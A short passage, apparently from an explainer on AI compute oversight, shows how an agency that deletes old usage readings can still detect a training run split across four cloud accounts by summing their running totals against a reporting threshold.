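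The cost of deletion is smaller than it may seem. Suppose a developer spreads one training run over four cloud accounts, and each has reached 3 × 10²⁴ operations when a whistleblower reveals the connection. The agency has deleted all readings more than two weeks old, but it can still add the four running totals:

4 × 3 × 10²⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is above the threshold. The agency can no longer check whether the four jobs had been running in step for months, so it would need other evidence that they belonged together, such as invoices or the whistleblower's documents.
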